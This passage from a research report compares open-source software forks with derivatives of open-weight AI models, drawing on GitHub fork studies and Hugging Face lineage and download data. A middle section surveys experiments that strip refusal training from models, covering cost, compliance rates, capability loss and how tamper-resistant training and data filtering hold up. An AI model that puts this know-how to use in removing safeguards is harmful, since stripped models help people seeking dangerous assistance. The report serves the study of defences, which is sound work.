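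Most of these forks were the work of outsiders. About three quarters of the respondents said an individual had decided to make the fork, and 72% said none of the original project's developers had helped maintain it in its first six months. OpenTofu's lack of Terraform developers is therefore typical of these forks.

Maintainers seem to accept most contributions, though. Zhu and colleagues found that maintainers merged about 90% of pull requests, but that the median fork had submitted only 7% of its commits. When the researchers examined 5,000 rejected pull requests from forks, only 17% had drawn any technical objection. Others duplicated existing work, broke the project's rules for contributors, or did not fit the maintainers' plans.

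The most likely explanation is that fork owners submit the changes they expect the maintainers to accept and keep the rest in their forks. One respondent in Businge and colleagues' study had forked a project to add a feature he "knew would not get merged".

### Who takes over an abandoned project

People seldom rescue abandoned software by forking it. Continuation forks made up a fifth of the Wikipedia catalogue, but on GitHub only 1,052 of the 15,306 hard forks (6.9%) began from an inactive project, and 40% of those stopped within two quarters.

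Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, identified 104 projects among the 5,000 most popular repositories on GitHub whose developers had given up on them. These projects had a median of 400 forks each, but in three quarters of cases even the fork with the most stars had 13 or fewer.

Tens of thousands of forks produced two prominent successors. One continued an audio player and had 1,080 stars and 70 contributors. The other came from a programming tool for Android and had 6,178 stars and Google's backing. Stars measure attention, not development, and some of the obscure forks may have served their owners well. But few users of a dead project can have moved to a fork that hardly anyone had noticed.

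New developers rescue abandoned projects much more often in the original repository than through a fork. Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects and estimated which core developers each one depended on, roughly the smallest group who were the main authors of half its files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person. The study counted developers as having left if they made no commits for at least a year. By that measure, 315 projects had lost all their core developers at some point, and new core developers then took over 128 of them, or 41%.

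In 86% of those rescues, one new core developer was enough. About half of the rescued projects relied on people who had contributed before, and most of the others on newcomers. Of the 32 rescuers who explained their motives, 17 said they had been using the software. The barrier rescuers named most often was lack of time, followed by difficulty in getting permission to change the original repository.

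Few people choose to fork a project, even though a fork removes the need for permission. The original repository already has the name, the links and the users, which may be worth a long wait for access. Coelho and Valente saw the same preference for the original repository among projects that had nearly failed but recovered. Where they could trace how a project recovered, it had attracted new core developers, changed hands or moved to an organisation's account.

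Avelino and colleagues excluded forks from their sample, so their 41% is not a survival rate for forks. Their study still shows how much can depend on one motivated person.

### Upkeep and the death of forks

None of the GitHub studies directly tests Wheeler's idea that forks fail because of the effort of continuing them. Zhou and colleagues recorded when forks stopped but not why, and most of the people they interviewed had forks that were still active. There is good evidence that upkeep is a burden, but weaker evidence that it causes people to abandon their forks.

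Because a fork shares code with the original, its owner, like the leaders of DrProject, has to copy each relevant fix or do without it. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) cites an earlier finding that 20.5% of patches need to be copied between forked projects. Zhou and colleagues interviewed one owner who could copy only small improvements because his fork had changed too much for the larger ones. Another had copied changes so often that he kept getting half-finished features.

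Most owners seem to give up on exchanging code, or never try. Only about 16% of the hard forks had ever passed changes to or from the original. *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems* (Businge, Openja and colleagues, 2022) studied only forks with their own entry in an official app store or package registry, to avoid having to tell hard forks from social ones. It also found little exchange. The most common method of combining code appeared in 33% of the pairs of original and fork in Android, 18% in .NET and 11% in JavaScript.

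In the survey by Businge and colleagues, about half of the respondents had never discussed the project's direction with the original's developers. The obstacles they described were mostly their reasons for forking: different goals, unresponsive or hostile maintainers, and separate teams. A change of licence could also prevent them from sharing code.

Missed fixes can be dangerous. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 153 cases in which a security fix in one version of a program might be relevant to another, and found 83 in which the other version still appeared to be vulnerable. They also describe tokio-tar, a fork of a library for unpacking archive files. More programs relied on it than on any other version, but its maintainers had effectively abandoned it without telling anyone. When researchers found a flaw in 2025 that could let an attacker run code on a user's machine, nobody was going to repair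 tokio-tar, so its users had to move to another fork.

People kept using tokio-tar after its maintenance ended, and this is common for software in general. *MALTA* (2026) cites a study of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in which developers abandoned 15% of the packages within six years. According to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024), most projects that rely on an abandoned npm package never remove or replace it. Knowing when maintenance ended therefore doesn't help much in predicting when people will stop using a program.

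The best evidence on why maintainers stop comes from Coelho and Valente, who asked developers why 104 ordinary projects had failed. Some of the reasons had to do with upkeep, namely lack of time (18 projects), outdated technology (14) and code that was too hard to maintain (seven). But competitors had displaced 27 projects, 20 no longer served a purpose, and 18 developers had lost interest. If forks fail for similar reasons, many end because nobody needs them any more, and easier maintenance would not have saved them.

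Coelho and Valente also heard from 17 developers who had stopped work because they considered their projects finished. The study did not count these projects as failures. One developer said his program would need no updates for many years because it relied only on Git and Unix tools that hardly change. Few programs are finished in this sense, but those that are may be a closer parallel to a set of model weights than most software is.

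## Experiments on removing refusals: cost, success and side effects

The DrProject team needed about four months of development to turn Trac into a separate program. Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes far less work. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring the resources it requires, and their results are relevant to Wheeler's argument about the effort needed to continue a fork.

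### The first prices, from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten examples through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. This cost less than $0.20 and made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. A similar attack worked on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which anyone could download. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, so removing refusals takes much less work than adding them.

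The researchers also fine-tuned both models on ordinary, harmless material, and this too made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, though to a lesser extent. Some derivatives therefore lose part of their refusal training by accident. They don't count as stripped models, because nobody set out to remove refusals, and a search for "uncensored" would miss them.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA, a common type of adapter, to remove refusals from a model ten times as large. They spent less than $200 on renting one graphics processor (GPU) and generating training examples. Meta's original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the altered model refused five (0.6%). The altered model also scored one percentage point higher than the original on each of two tests of general ability.

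These prices are now three years old, and both models are obsolete.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually report the hardware they used but not the cost. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, removed refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its software can process models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The 405-billion-parameter model required separate code that worked on a compressed version.

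If each GPU rents for $4 an hour (an assumed price), a machine with eight of them costs $32 an hour, or $768 for a full day. A small company could afford a full day, and a hobbyist could afford a few hours. Smaller models need less hardware. Lermen and colleagues used only one GPU for a model with 70 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger figure. It tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b before the model's release, and assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million. That budget was for making the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and someone who only wants it to stop refusing does not need that much. The researchers also reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining its scores on general tests, but they did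 not publish the cost of that step.

The best public assessment for 2026 is *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a July article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. It describes removing refusals as neither difficult nor necessarily expensive, although the $200 figure it cites dates from 2023. According to the article, removal gets harder as models get larger, but people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of their release. Someone has also removed them from Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

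Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what it costs to remove refusals from a current model. If the model fits on a single GPU, $200 is probably still a reasonable upper limit. The larger saving since 2023 may be in labour, because Heretic, the tool that set off the surge in new variants in late 2025, automates the work.

At these prices, keeping up with new base models costs a producer little money. Producers of stripped models who give up are more likely to do so because they are bored or users aren't interested than because of the expense, except perhaps with the very largest models.

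### How much difference removal makes

Dombrowski and colleagues set out to measure the safety gap, their term for how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and tested its knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions on related subjects. Refusal training hardly affected the test score, because models rarely refuse harmless questions and the researchers read each answer in a way that worked even when a model would have refused.

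In the study, a model's effective dangerous capability is the share of questions it answers correctly multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the stripped model's score minus the intact model's score. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 73%. Its score therefore rose from 0 to 0.53 (0.73 × 0.73), a gap of 0.53.

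The table gives the biology results for models whose safeguards the researchers removed by fine-tuning. The scores and gaps are calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| Model | Correct answers, before and after | Dangerous requests complied with, before and after | Score, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0, 0.53 | 0.53 |
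| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51%, 45% | 74%, 51% | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75%, 75% | 43%, 98% | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81%, 82% | 20%, 95% | 0.16, 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84%, 84% | 21%, 92% | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between intact and stripped models widens as models get larger. This is broadly true, but the reasons differ between the two families. Most of the intact Llama models refused nearly everything regardless of size, so the gap grew because the larger stripped models had more knowledge and complied more often. Among the Qwen models, a good part of the growth came from the larger intact models refusing more. The smallest intact model complied with 74% of dangerous requests, so it had little refusal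 training to remove, whereas the larger ones refused about 80%.

The trend is also less regular than the conclusion suggests. The intact Llama 3.3 70B complied fairly often, so its gap is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model's. The researchers left the older Llama 3.1 70B out of their graphs because its results overlapped with Llama 3.3 70B's. But the intact Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% of dangerous biology requests, and its gap was only 0.34. The stripped models' own scores are firmer evidence of a trend, since they rose with size almost without exception.

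The scores should be read with some caution. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score about 0.25. The study also measured knowledge and compliance on different questions. A model that can pick the right answer from a list may be unable to guide someone through a difficult procedure, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure could overstate the danger.

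### What the models lose

The multiple-choice scores barely changed when the researchers removed refusals, but a second test showed damage. They asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the answers. Fine-tuning lowered the rating of Llama 3.1 8B from 93% to 70%. The 405-billion-parameter model's rating fell only from 97% to 92%, and larger models generally lost less.

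Direct weight editing did better on both counts. In every model of 7 billion parameters or more that the team managed to edit, compliance with dangerous biology requests rose to at least 98%, and the trivia rating stayed within about one point of the original. But the method failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers could not produce a good edited version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. *Guardrails Under Test* also warns of measurable losses in models stripped of their safeguards, so removing refusals with little side effect is possible but far from guaranteed.

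Dombrowski and colleagues also confirmed that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally remove many of a model's refusals. After training on examples with only safe answers, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 74% to 86% of dangerous biology requests, at least as many as after deliberate removal by fine-tuning. Counting only models whose refusals were deliberately removed will therefore underestimate how many models no longer refuse.

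### Whether removal is getting harder

Developers have had three years to respond to these findings. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models, using a type of edit that needs only one GPU, and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

One defence is tamper-resistant training, in which a developer trains a model to keep refusing even after someone alters it. Developers often do this by simulating attacks during training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with such defences. They made 40 attempts at each of nine types of attack on each model. From these, they picked the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%.

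The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. At least one attack on each of the 21 models, including the defended ones, produced an average score above 0.74.

Up to 360 attempts per model is more than most hobbyists would make, so these results describe a persistent attacker. But only one person has to succeed, because everyone else can download the working version once it is published. A defence that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may therefore delay the release of a stripped model but not prevent it.

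Developers of these defences have also tended to overrate them. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper's team, who observed that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small update to the weights. When other researchers test the defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at most make removing them sufficiently burdensome.

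Another approach is to build safety into pretraining instead of adding it afterwards. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared versions of one small model that differed in their training material. Some were trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. Others were also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, labels marking harmful text, examples of refusals, or a combination of these. The researchers applied the same edit to each version and gave it 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

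The version that combined all the measures still refused most harmful requests after the edit and changed the least. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other before the edit, but complied with many of them afterward. This is likely because a single kind of safety training makes refusals depend on one feature of the model, which a simple edit can remove, while several kinds spread them more widely.

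Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile approach. This is plausible, and two ordinary models in their study, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3, did lose refusals. But none of their specially pretrained versions had refusal examples without other safety measures, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of refusal examples alone. It also tested only one pretraining recipe, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers did not try fine-tuning. Qwen3 lost no refusals under their edit, but Hossain and colleagues found effective attacks on Qwen3 models, so a model's resistance to one method is weak evidence that it will resist others.

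### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Developers who expect people to remove a model's refusals can also try to limit what the model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A version that used a second AI model to review doubtful documents took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

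The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions related to biological threats. Without a list of answer options, they did no better than chance on those questions. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering largely withstood this, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

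This is the best result for any of the defences, but the attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, which comes to $136 at the same assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. That is less than Lermen and colleagues' budget in 2023. We can't tell from this experiment how the models would hold up against someone who spent a hundred times as much.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the missing information. The filtered models could use it about as well as an ordinary model would be expected to. Adding a tamper-resistant method helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That holds for a simple fact, but less so for a long technical paper that the attacker cannot understand.

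OpenAI had less success with a milder version of the idea. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no substantial effect. Halving the data still leaves plenty to learn from, which may explain why the result differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*, but the projects differed in too many other ways to be sure.

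Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity and the refusal of harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because the same knowledge is useful for attack and defence. Filtering therefore does not hinder someone who removes a model's safeguards so that it will swear or write violent fiction.

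In subjects where filtering works, it makes the comparison with software more exact. Removing refusals is like deleting a check that stops a program from using a function it already has. Filtering is like leaving the function out, so anyone who forks the program has to build it, which takes data, expertise and computing power that a typical hobbyist may lack.

### Compliance without ability

A model that rarely refuses may still give useless answers. Hossain and colleagues set their 10% limit on lost ability for this reason. Without it, their search also found models that complied with harmful requests but were so damaged that they might have been of little practical help to an attacker.

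A model with its refusals removed can also be undamaged but lack the knowledge to answer. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come closest to this condition, although O'Brien and colleagues had given most of them no refusal training to remove. Their test was in one respect harder than removing refusals, because they tried to teach the models the missing subject, while removing refusals adds no knowledge.

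The gpt-oss experiment shows that a stronger model can be far more willing than able to help with dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and then trained it further in biology, including how to search the web for answers. The resulting model scored slightly higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" level of risk, which for biology means being able to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

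OpenAI had a stake in this result because it was deciding whether to release the model, but it also had better training tools than almost any attacker. A more serious limitation is that the finding covers only what one model could do in August 2025, and each generation of base models starts with more knowledge. Even if a model with its safeguards removed knows too little to be dangerous, its successor may know enough, unless the developer has kept the relevant knowledge out of both.

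A model can also attempt harmful tasks without anyone having removed its safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI, examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K2, shortly before the company published its weights (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to *Guardrails Under Test*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits, and it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Removing refusals would have changed little for this kind of request, because the model was limited more by its ability than by its safeguards.

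Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. If somebody removed the safeguards from a model of that size, most people would probably use it through a hosted service, which the authorities could in principle shut down.

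## Lineage and download records: how derivative models spread in general

Most derivatives on Hugging Face have nothing to do with refusals. People make them to translate, write code, transcribe speech or draw in a particular style. These ordinary derivatives are a baseline for judging stripped models. If a few stripped models get nearly all the downloads, for example, that is only remarkable if downloads are less concentrated among derivatives in general.

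### Building family trees from labels

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from the metadata that Hugging Face keeps for each model, such as its creation date, licence, languages and downloads. They linked each model to any parent its uploader had named, then followed the links to find every model descended from the same base model.

IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had a family of 147 models spanning five generations. Five of the base model's 18 children were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

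Many families have this wide, shallow shape because most people work from a famous original rather than from each other's versions, but some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Language models tend to have deeper trees than vision models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that over 96% of vision models were one step from their base model, compared with 55% of language models. It also found that 99.41% of compressed models had no children, presumably because people who want to train a model further start from the full-precision version. A redistributor's copy therefore almost never has descendants, however many people download it.

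The ten largest families in the data of Laufer and colleagues grew along S-curves: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. New products often spread this way, and here the slowdown probably comes from people moving on to newer base models. But families picked for their size are as unrepresentative as forks picked from Wikipedia, and most base models never attract enough derivatives to form a curve. A family can also stay online indefinitely after it stops growing, so the flat end of an S-curve is evidence about whether people are still building on the family, not about whether its models are still available.

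### Siblings that resemble each other

The same study scored the similarity of pairs of models by how much the terms in their metadata overlapped, giving rare terms more weight than common ones. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. Surprisingly, siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more like each other than like the parent.

If changes were random, models would resemble their parent more than their siblings. Suppose a parent has 20 traits and two of them change at random in each child. Each child still shares 18 traits with the parent, but two siblings usually share only 16, because different traits changed in each. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same ways. For instance, a company might release a model with ten languages, a long description and a restrictive licence,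 and several hobbyists might each republish it as an English-only model with a short description and a permissive licence.

Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives listed fewer languages than their parents, moved towards English, and had descriptions about half as long. Around 30% of derivatives had descriptions containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Some of the resemblance between sibling models may therefore come from the tools, since two people who use the same fine-tuning software will get similar pages whatever they train. The findings are good evidence that people publish derivatives in similar ways, but they give little indication of whether the models themselves behave alike.

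### Licences that loosen

In 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, the child had a different licence from its parent. The ordering of the 20 most common licences that best matched the direction of these changes fitted 84% of them. It begins mostly with licences that companies such as Google and Meta wrote for their own models, and ends with permissive and "copyleft" licences. Copyleft licences let people share and adapt a work if they pass on the same terms.

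Google's Gemma licence bans sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives that have a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and habit influence the choice of licence more than fear of legal enforcement does. The pattern could also come from careless uploaders who pick a familiar licence without reading the parent model's terms.

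The developers of OpenTofu and Valkey kept open-source licences that explicitly allowed them to fork, whereas people who relabel a Gemma derivative may be dropping conditions they have no right to drop. They do it often enough to suggest that few of them expect trouble. A base-model licence that bans certain uses is therefore unlikely to stop many people from publishing a version with its safeguards removed.

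### Who gets the downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download logs, which cover June 2020 to August 2025 and about 2.2 billion downloads. To reduce the effect of automated requests, the researchers counted at most one download per user per model per day. More than half of the 1.88 million models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads in total, so most public models, like most GitHub forks, get very little attention. The researchers excluded these models, which removed only 2.4% of the downloads.

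The researchers then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and had people with a computer science background record how each was made. Over the whole period, 21% of downloads went to models made by ordinary fine-tuning of an existing model, 16% to models whose makers had continued the parent's pretraining, and 4% to compressed versions. About 7% went to models that had been through two or more rounds of changes. These shares are rough. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives 21% for fine-tuning in a chart's caption but 14.4% in the chart itself, with a similar mismatch for compression.

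There was also a large shift in downloads between models made with different methods, which the totals don't show. The next table gives the share of downloads for each of three methods.

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar light fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

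Compression became more common because models got larger. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so a minority of users accounts for most of the increase.

Redistributors have benefited most from this. Among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models for a program called LM Studio, had the most downloads. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. Together with two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, it had nearly a quarter. Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers. A closer parallel may be the volunteers who package programs for Linux distributions, since they also convert other people's work into a form that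 ordinary users can install.

A derivative with modest download numbers on its producer's page may still have many users, because people can get it from someone else's page. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that half of all models with children have fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

### What popular models have in common

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, asked what distinguishes popular models from the rest. They collected data on 2.67 million models on 28 February 2026 and removed those less than six months old or smaller than 300 MiB, which left 967,002. They studied only the 66,909 (7%) that had two or more likes, the site's equivalent of GitHub stars, so even their "unpopular" models had more likes than most.

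The study ranked the models by likes and separately by downloads over the previous month. In each ranking, it compared the top 10% with the bottom 80% on 31 features, such as the length of the description, the number of files and the presence of a licence. The most consistent difference was in documentation. When ranked by downloads, popular models had a median description of 451 words, compared with 234 for unpopular ones. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and to GitHub. Most of the differences were statistically significant but very small, as often happens with samples of this size, and the rest were at most small by the usual standards.

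The features were more informative in combination. The researchers trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones, and it scored 0.86 for downloads on a measure called AUC, which means it would rank a random popular model above a random unpopular one 86% of the time. It was much worse at picking out the popular models from the full list. Of the models it labelled popular, 61% were, and it found only 44% of all the popular models.

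Compressed models made up 31.1% of unpopular models but only 14.7% of popular ones when popularity was measured by likes. The shares were almost the same when it was measured by downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a compressed copy because it is convenient but do not think of it as a separate model that deserves a like. If so, likes understate the reach of redistributors.

The study does not show, or claim to show, that a longer description attracts users. A well-known company is likely to write fuller documentation and would get more downloads anyway, and the researchers did not control for an uploader's reputation. They also did not include a variable for whether somebody had removed a model's refusals, so their results cannot show whether the word "uncensored" raises or lowers downloads.

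### A curve for the number of fine-tunes

It would be useful to predict how many derivatives a new base model will have. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to do this with a formula that Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published in 2013 for citations of scientific papers. A paper usually attracts a burst of citations and then fewer and fewer as its ideas age, and a base model might attract fine-tunes in the same way. The formula is:

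c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- c(t) is the total number of fine-tunes t months after the base model's release.
- m is a scaling constant. In the citation version it is 30, the typical number of references in a paper. Fine-tunes have no obvious equivalent, so Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1.
- λ, the relative fitness, is how attractive the base model is compared with others. With m fixed, λ alone determines the final total, which is m(exp(λ) − 1).
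- μ, the immediacy, sets how soon interest arrives. It is on a logarithmic scale, so a μ of ln 6 corresponds to six months.
- σ, the longevity, sets how long interest is drawn out. A larger σ means a slower decline.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

A hypothetical base model with m = 1, λ = 6, μ = ln 6 and σ = 1 would have about 19 fine-tunes after six months. At that point ln t equals μ, so Φ is 0.5, the exponent is half of 6, and the total is exp(3) − 1.

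| Months since release | Φ | λΦ | Fine-tunes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 4.54 | 92 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 5.50 | 244 |
| No limit | 1 | 6 | 402 |

Growth is fastest in about the thirteenth month, at roughly 15 new fine-tunes a month, and then slows. This produces an S-curve like those Laufer and colleagues saw in the largest families.

A small error in λ has a large effect on the predicted total because λ is inside an exponential. Suppose λ were 7 instead of 6, and μ slightly higher, corresponding to 7.2 months. The curve would still give about 3 fine-tunes at three months and 19 at six, so half a year of data would not be enough to distinguish it from the first. Yet it would level off at 1,096 fine-tunes instead of 402. The formula can therefore fit a finished history quite well and still predict poorly for a recently released model.

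### How well the curve fits

Bhandari and colleagues concluded that the curve fits most models well and that a minority are outliers. The fit looks worse in their list of fitted values for the 50 base models with the most fine-tunes.

For ten of the 50 models, the fitting procedure failed and returned the same three numbers. All ten came out between July and September 2024, so they were among the newest models in the data, for which a forecast would have been most useful. Another ten had a λ above 30,000. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 had a λ of about 528,000, which implies that its final total of fine-tunes would be a number with more than 229,000 digits.

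Many of the less extreme values are impossible too. The λ for Qwen1.5-0.5B was 21.2, which implies an eventual total of about 1.7 billion fine-tunes. With the other published values for that model, the equation gives over 6 million after a year, but the researchers' whole dataset had 714,018 models. Since the paper's graphs show curves that pass close to the real counts, either the published values or the published equation probably contains an error. Until someone finds the error, the general shape of the curve is more trustworthy than any number calculated from it.

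The counts may also be inaccurate. Bhandari and colleagues identified fine-tunes partly by name, and their top 50 includes little-known models called AIM, DREAM and EVA. They may have counted unrelated models as fine-tunes of these because the names contain the same common words.

Their finding on concentration does not depend on the curve. Of 4,121 base models, 52 (1.3%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes, and of 714,018 models, 249 (0.03%) accounted for 80% of all downloads. Errors in matching names could shift the first figure somewhat but are very unlikely to overturn the finding. Forks of popular GitHub projects are also concentrated, but apparently less so. Zhu and colleagues found that the top fifth of projects had 63% of the forks, though the two studies used very different thresholds, so the comparison is loose. If stripped models follow the general pattern, most of them will derive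 from a few base models, and most users will choose from a small number of stripped versions.

### The forecast for DeepSeek-R1

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the curve to downloads. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came out in January 2025 and became famous within days. They used 20 days of data to predict that it would reach 1.3 billion downloads by early April, 75 days after its release.

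R1 fell far short of this forecast on the best available count. Longpre and colleagues found that R1 was the most downloaded model created in the year to August 2025, but that it had only 2.8% of the downloads of models created that year. All models on Hugging Face had 2.2 billion downloads in five years. R1's share was of a smaller total, so it had at most about 62 million downloads. The forecast was therefore at least 21 times too high, even though R1 had four extra months to reach it.

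Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, while the public counter that Bhandari and colleagues relied on does not remove repeats in this way. The forecast could have been right on the public counter only if R1's users averaged at least 21 downloads each per day on the days they downloaded it. Some automated systems download that often, but it is hard to believe as an average.

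The error may have come from the data as well as the curve. Bhandari and colleagues describe the public figure as a model's total downloads, but by default it covers only the last 30 days. The two are the same for a model less than 30 days old, so this misunderstanding alone would not have distorted the R1 data. But if they added up their daily readings to get a running total, they would have counted each download again every day for up to 30 days, which could produce an overestimate about as large as the error.

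### What the records miss

Hugging Face does not verify the parent that an uploader names. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for checking lineage, cites Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Most models on the site name no parent, so the true families are larger than the trees that Laufer and colleagues drew.

The gaps are unlikely to be random, but it is hard to say which way they bias the data on stripped models. A producer who has broken the base model's licence has a reason not to name the base model. But producers also have a strong reason to name it, because people looking for an uncensored version of a particular model will search for that model's name.

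Deleted models also leave gaps in the lineage records. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* identified 33,870 models listed as the parent of another model, and 1,612 of them (4.8%) no longer existed on the site. One was the original page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was still listed as the parent of 3,038 other models. The model itself was still available. In the ranking by Longpre and colleagues of models uploaded in the year to August 2025, pages called stable-diffusion-v1-5 and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive came second and fifth, with 3.5% of downloads between them. The model dates from 2022, so these were evidently re-uploads. This is a clear case of persistence, but the model was very popular and many programs relied on it.

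The download history has the same gap. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* acknowledges that the history covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data. Any model that its owner or Hugging Face had removed by then is missing, along with its past downloads. If stripped models are more likely than others to be taken down, the record understates their downloads.

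Automated downloads, by contrast, inflate the figures. The program vLLM, which runs models on servers, fetches a small old Meta model called OPT-125M as part of its automated tests, so the model steadily registers downloads from computers that hardly use it. Longpre and colleagues therefore usually counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This filter is sensible for measuring current popularity, but it also discards any evidence that people still want a model after its first year. Researchers studying persistence need that evidence, so they would have to distinguish human from automated downloads in some other way.

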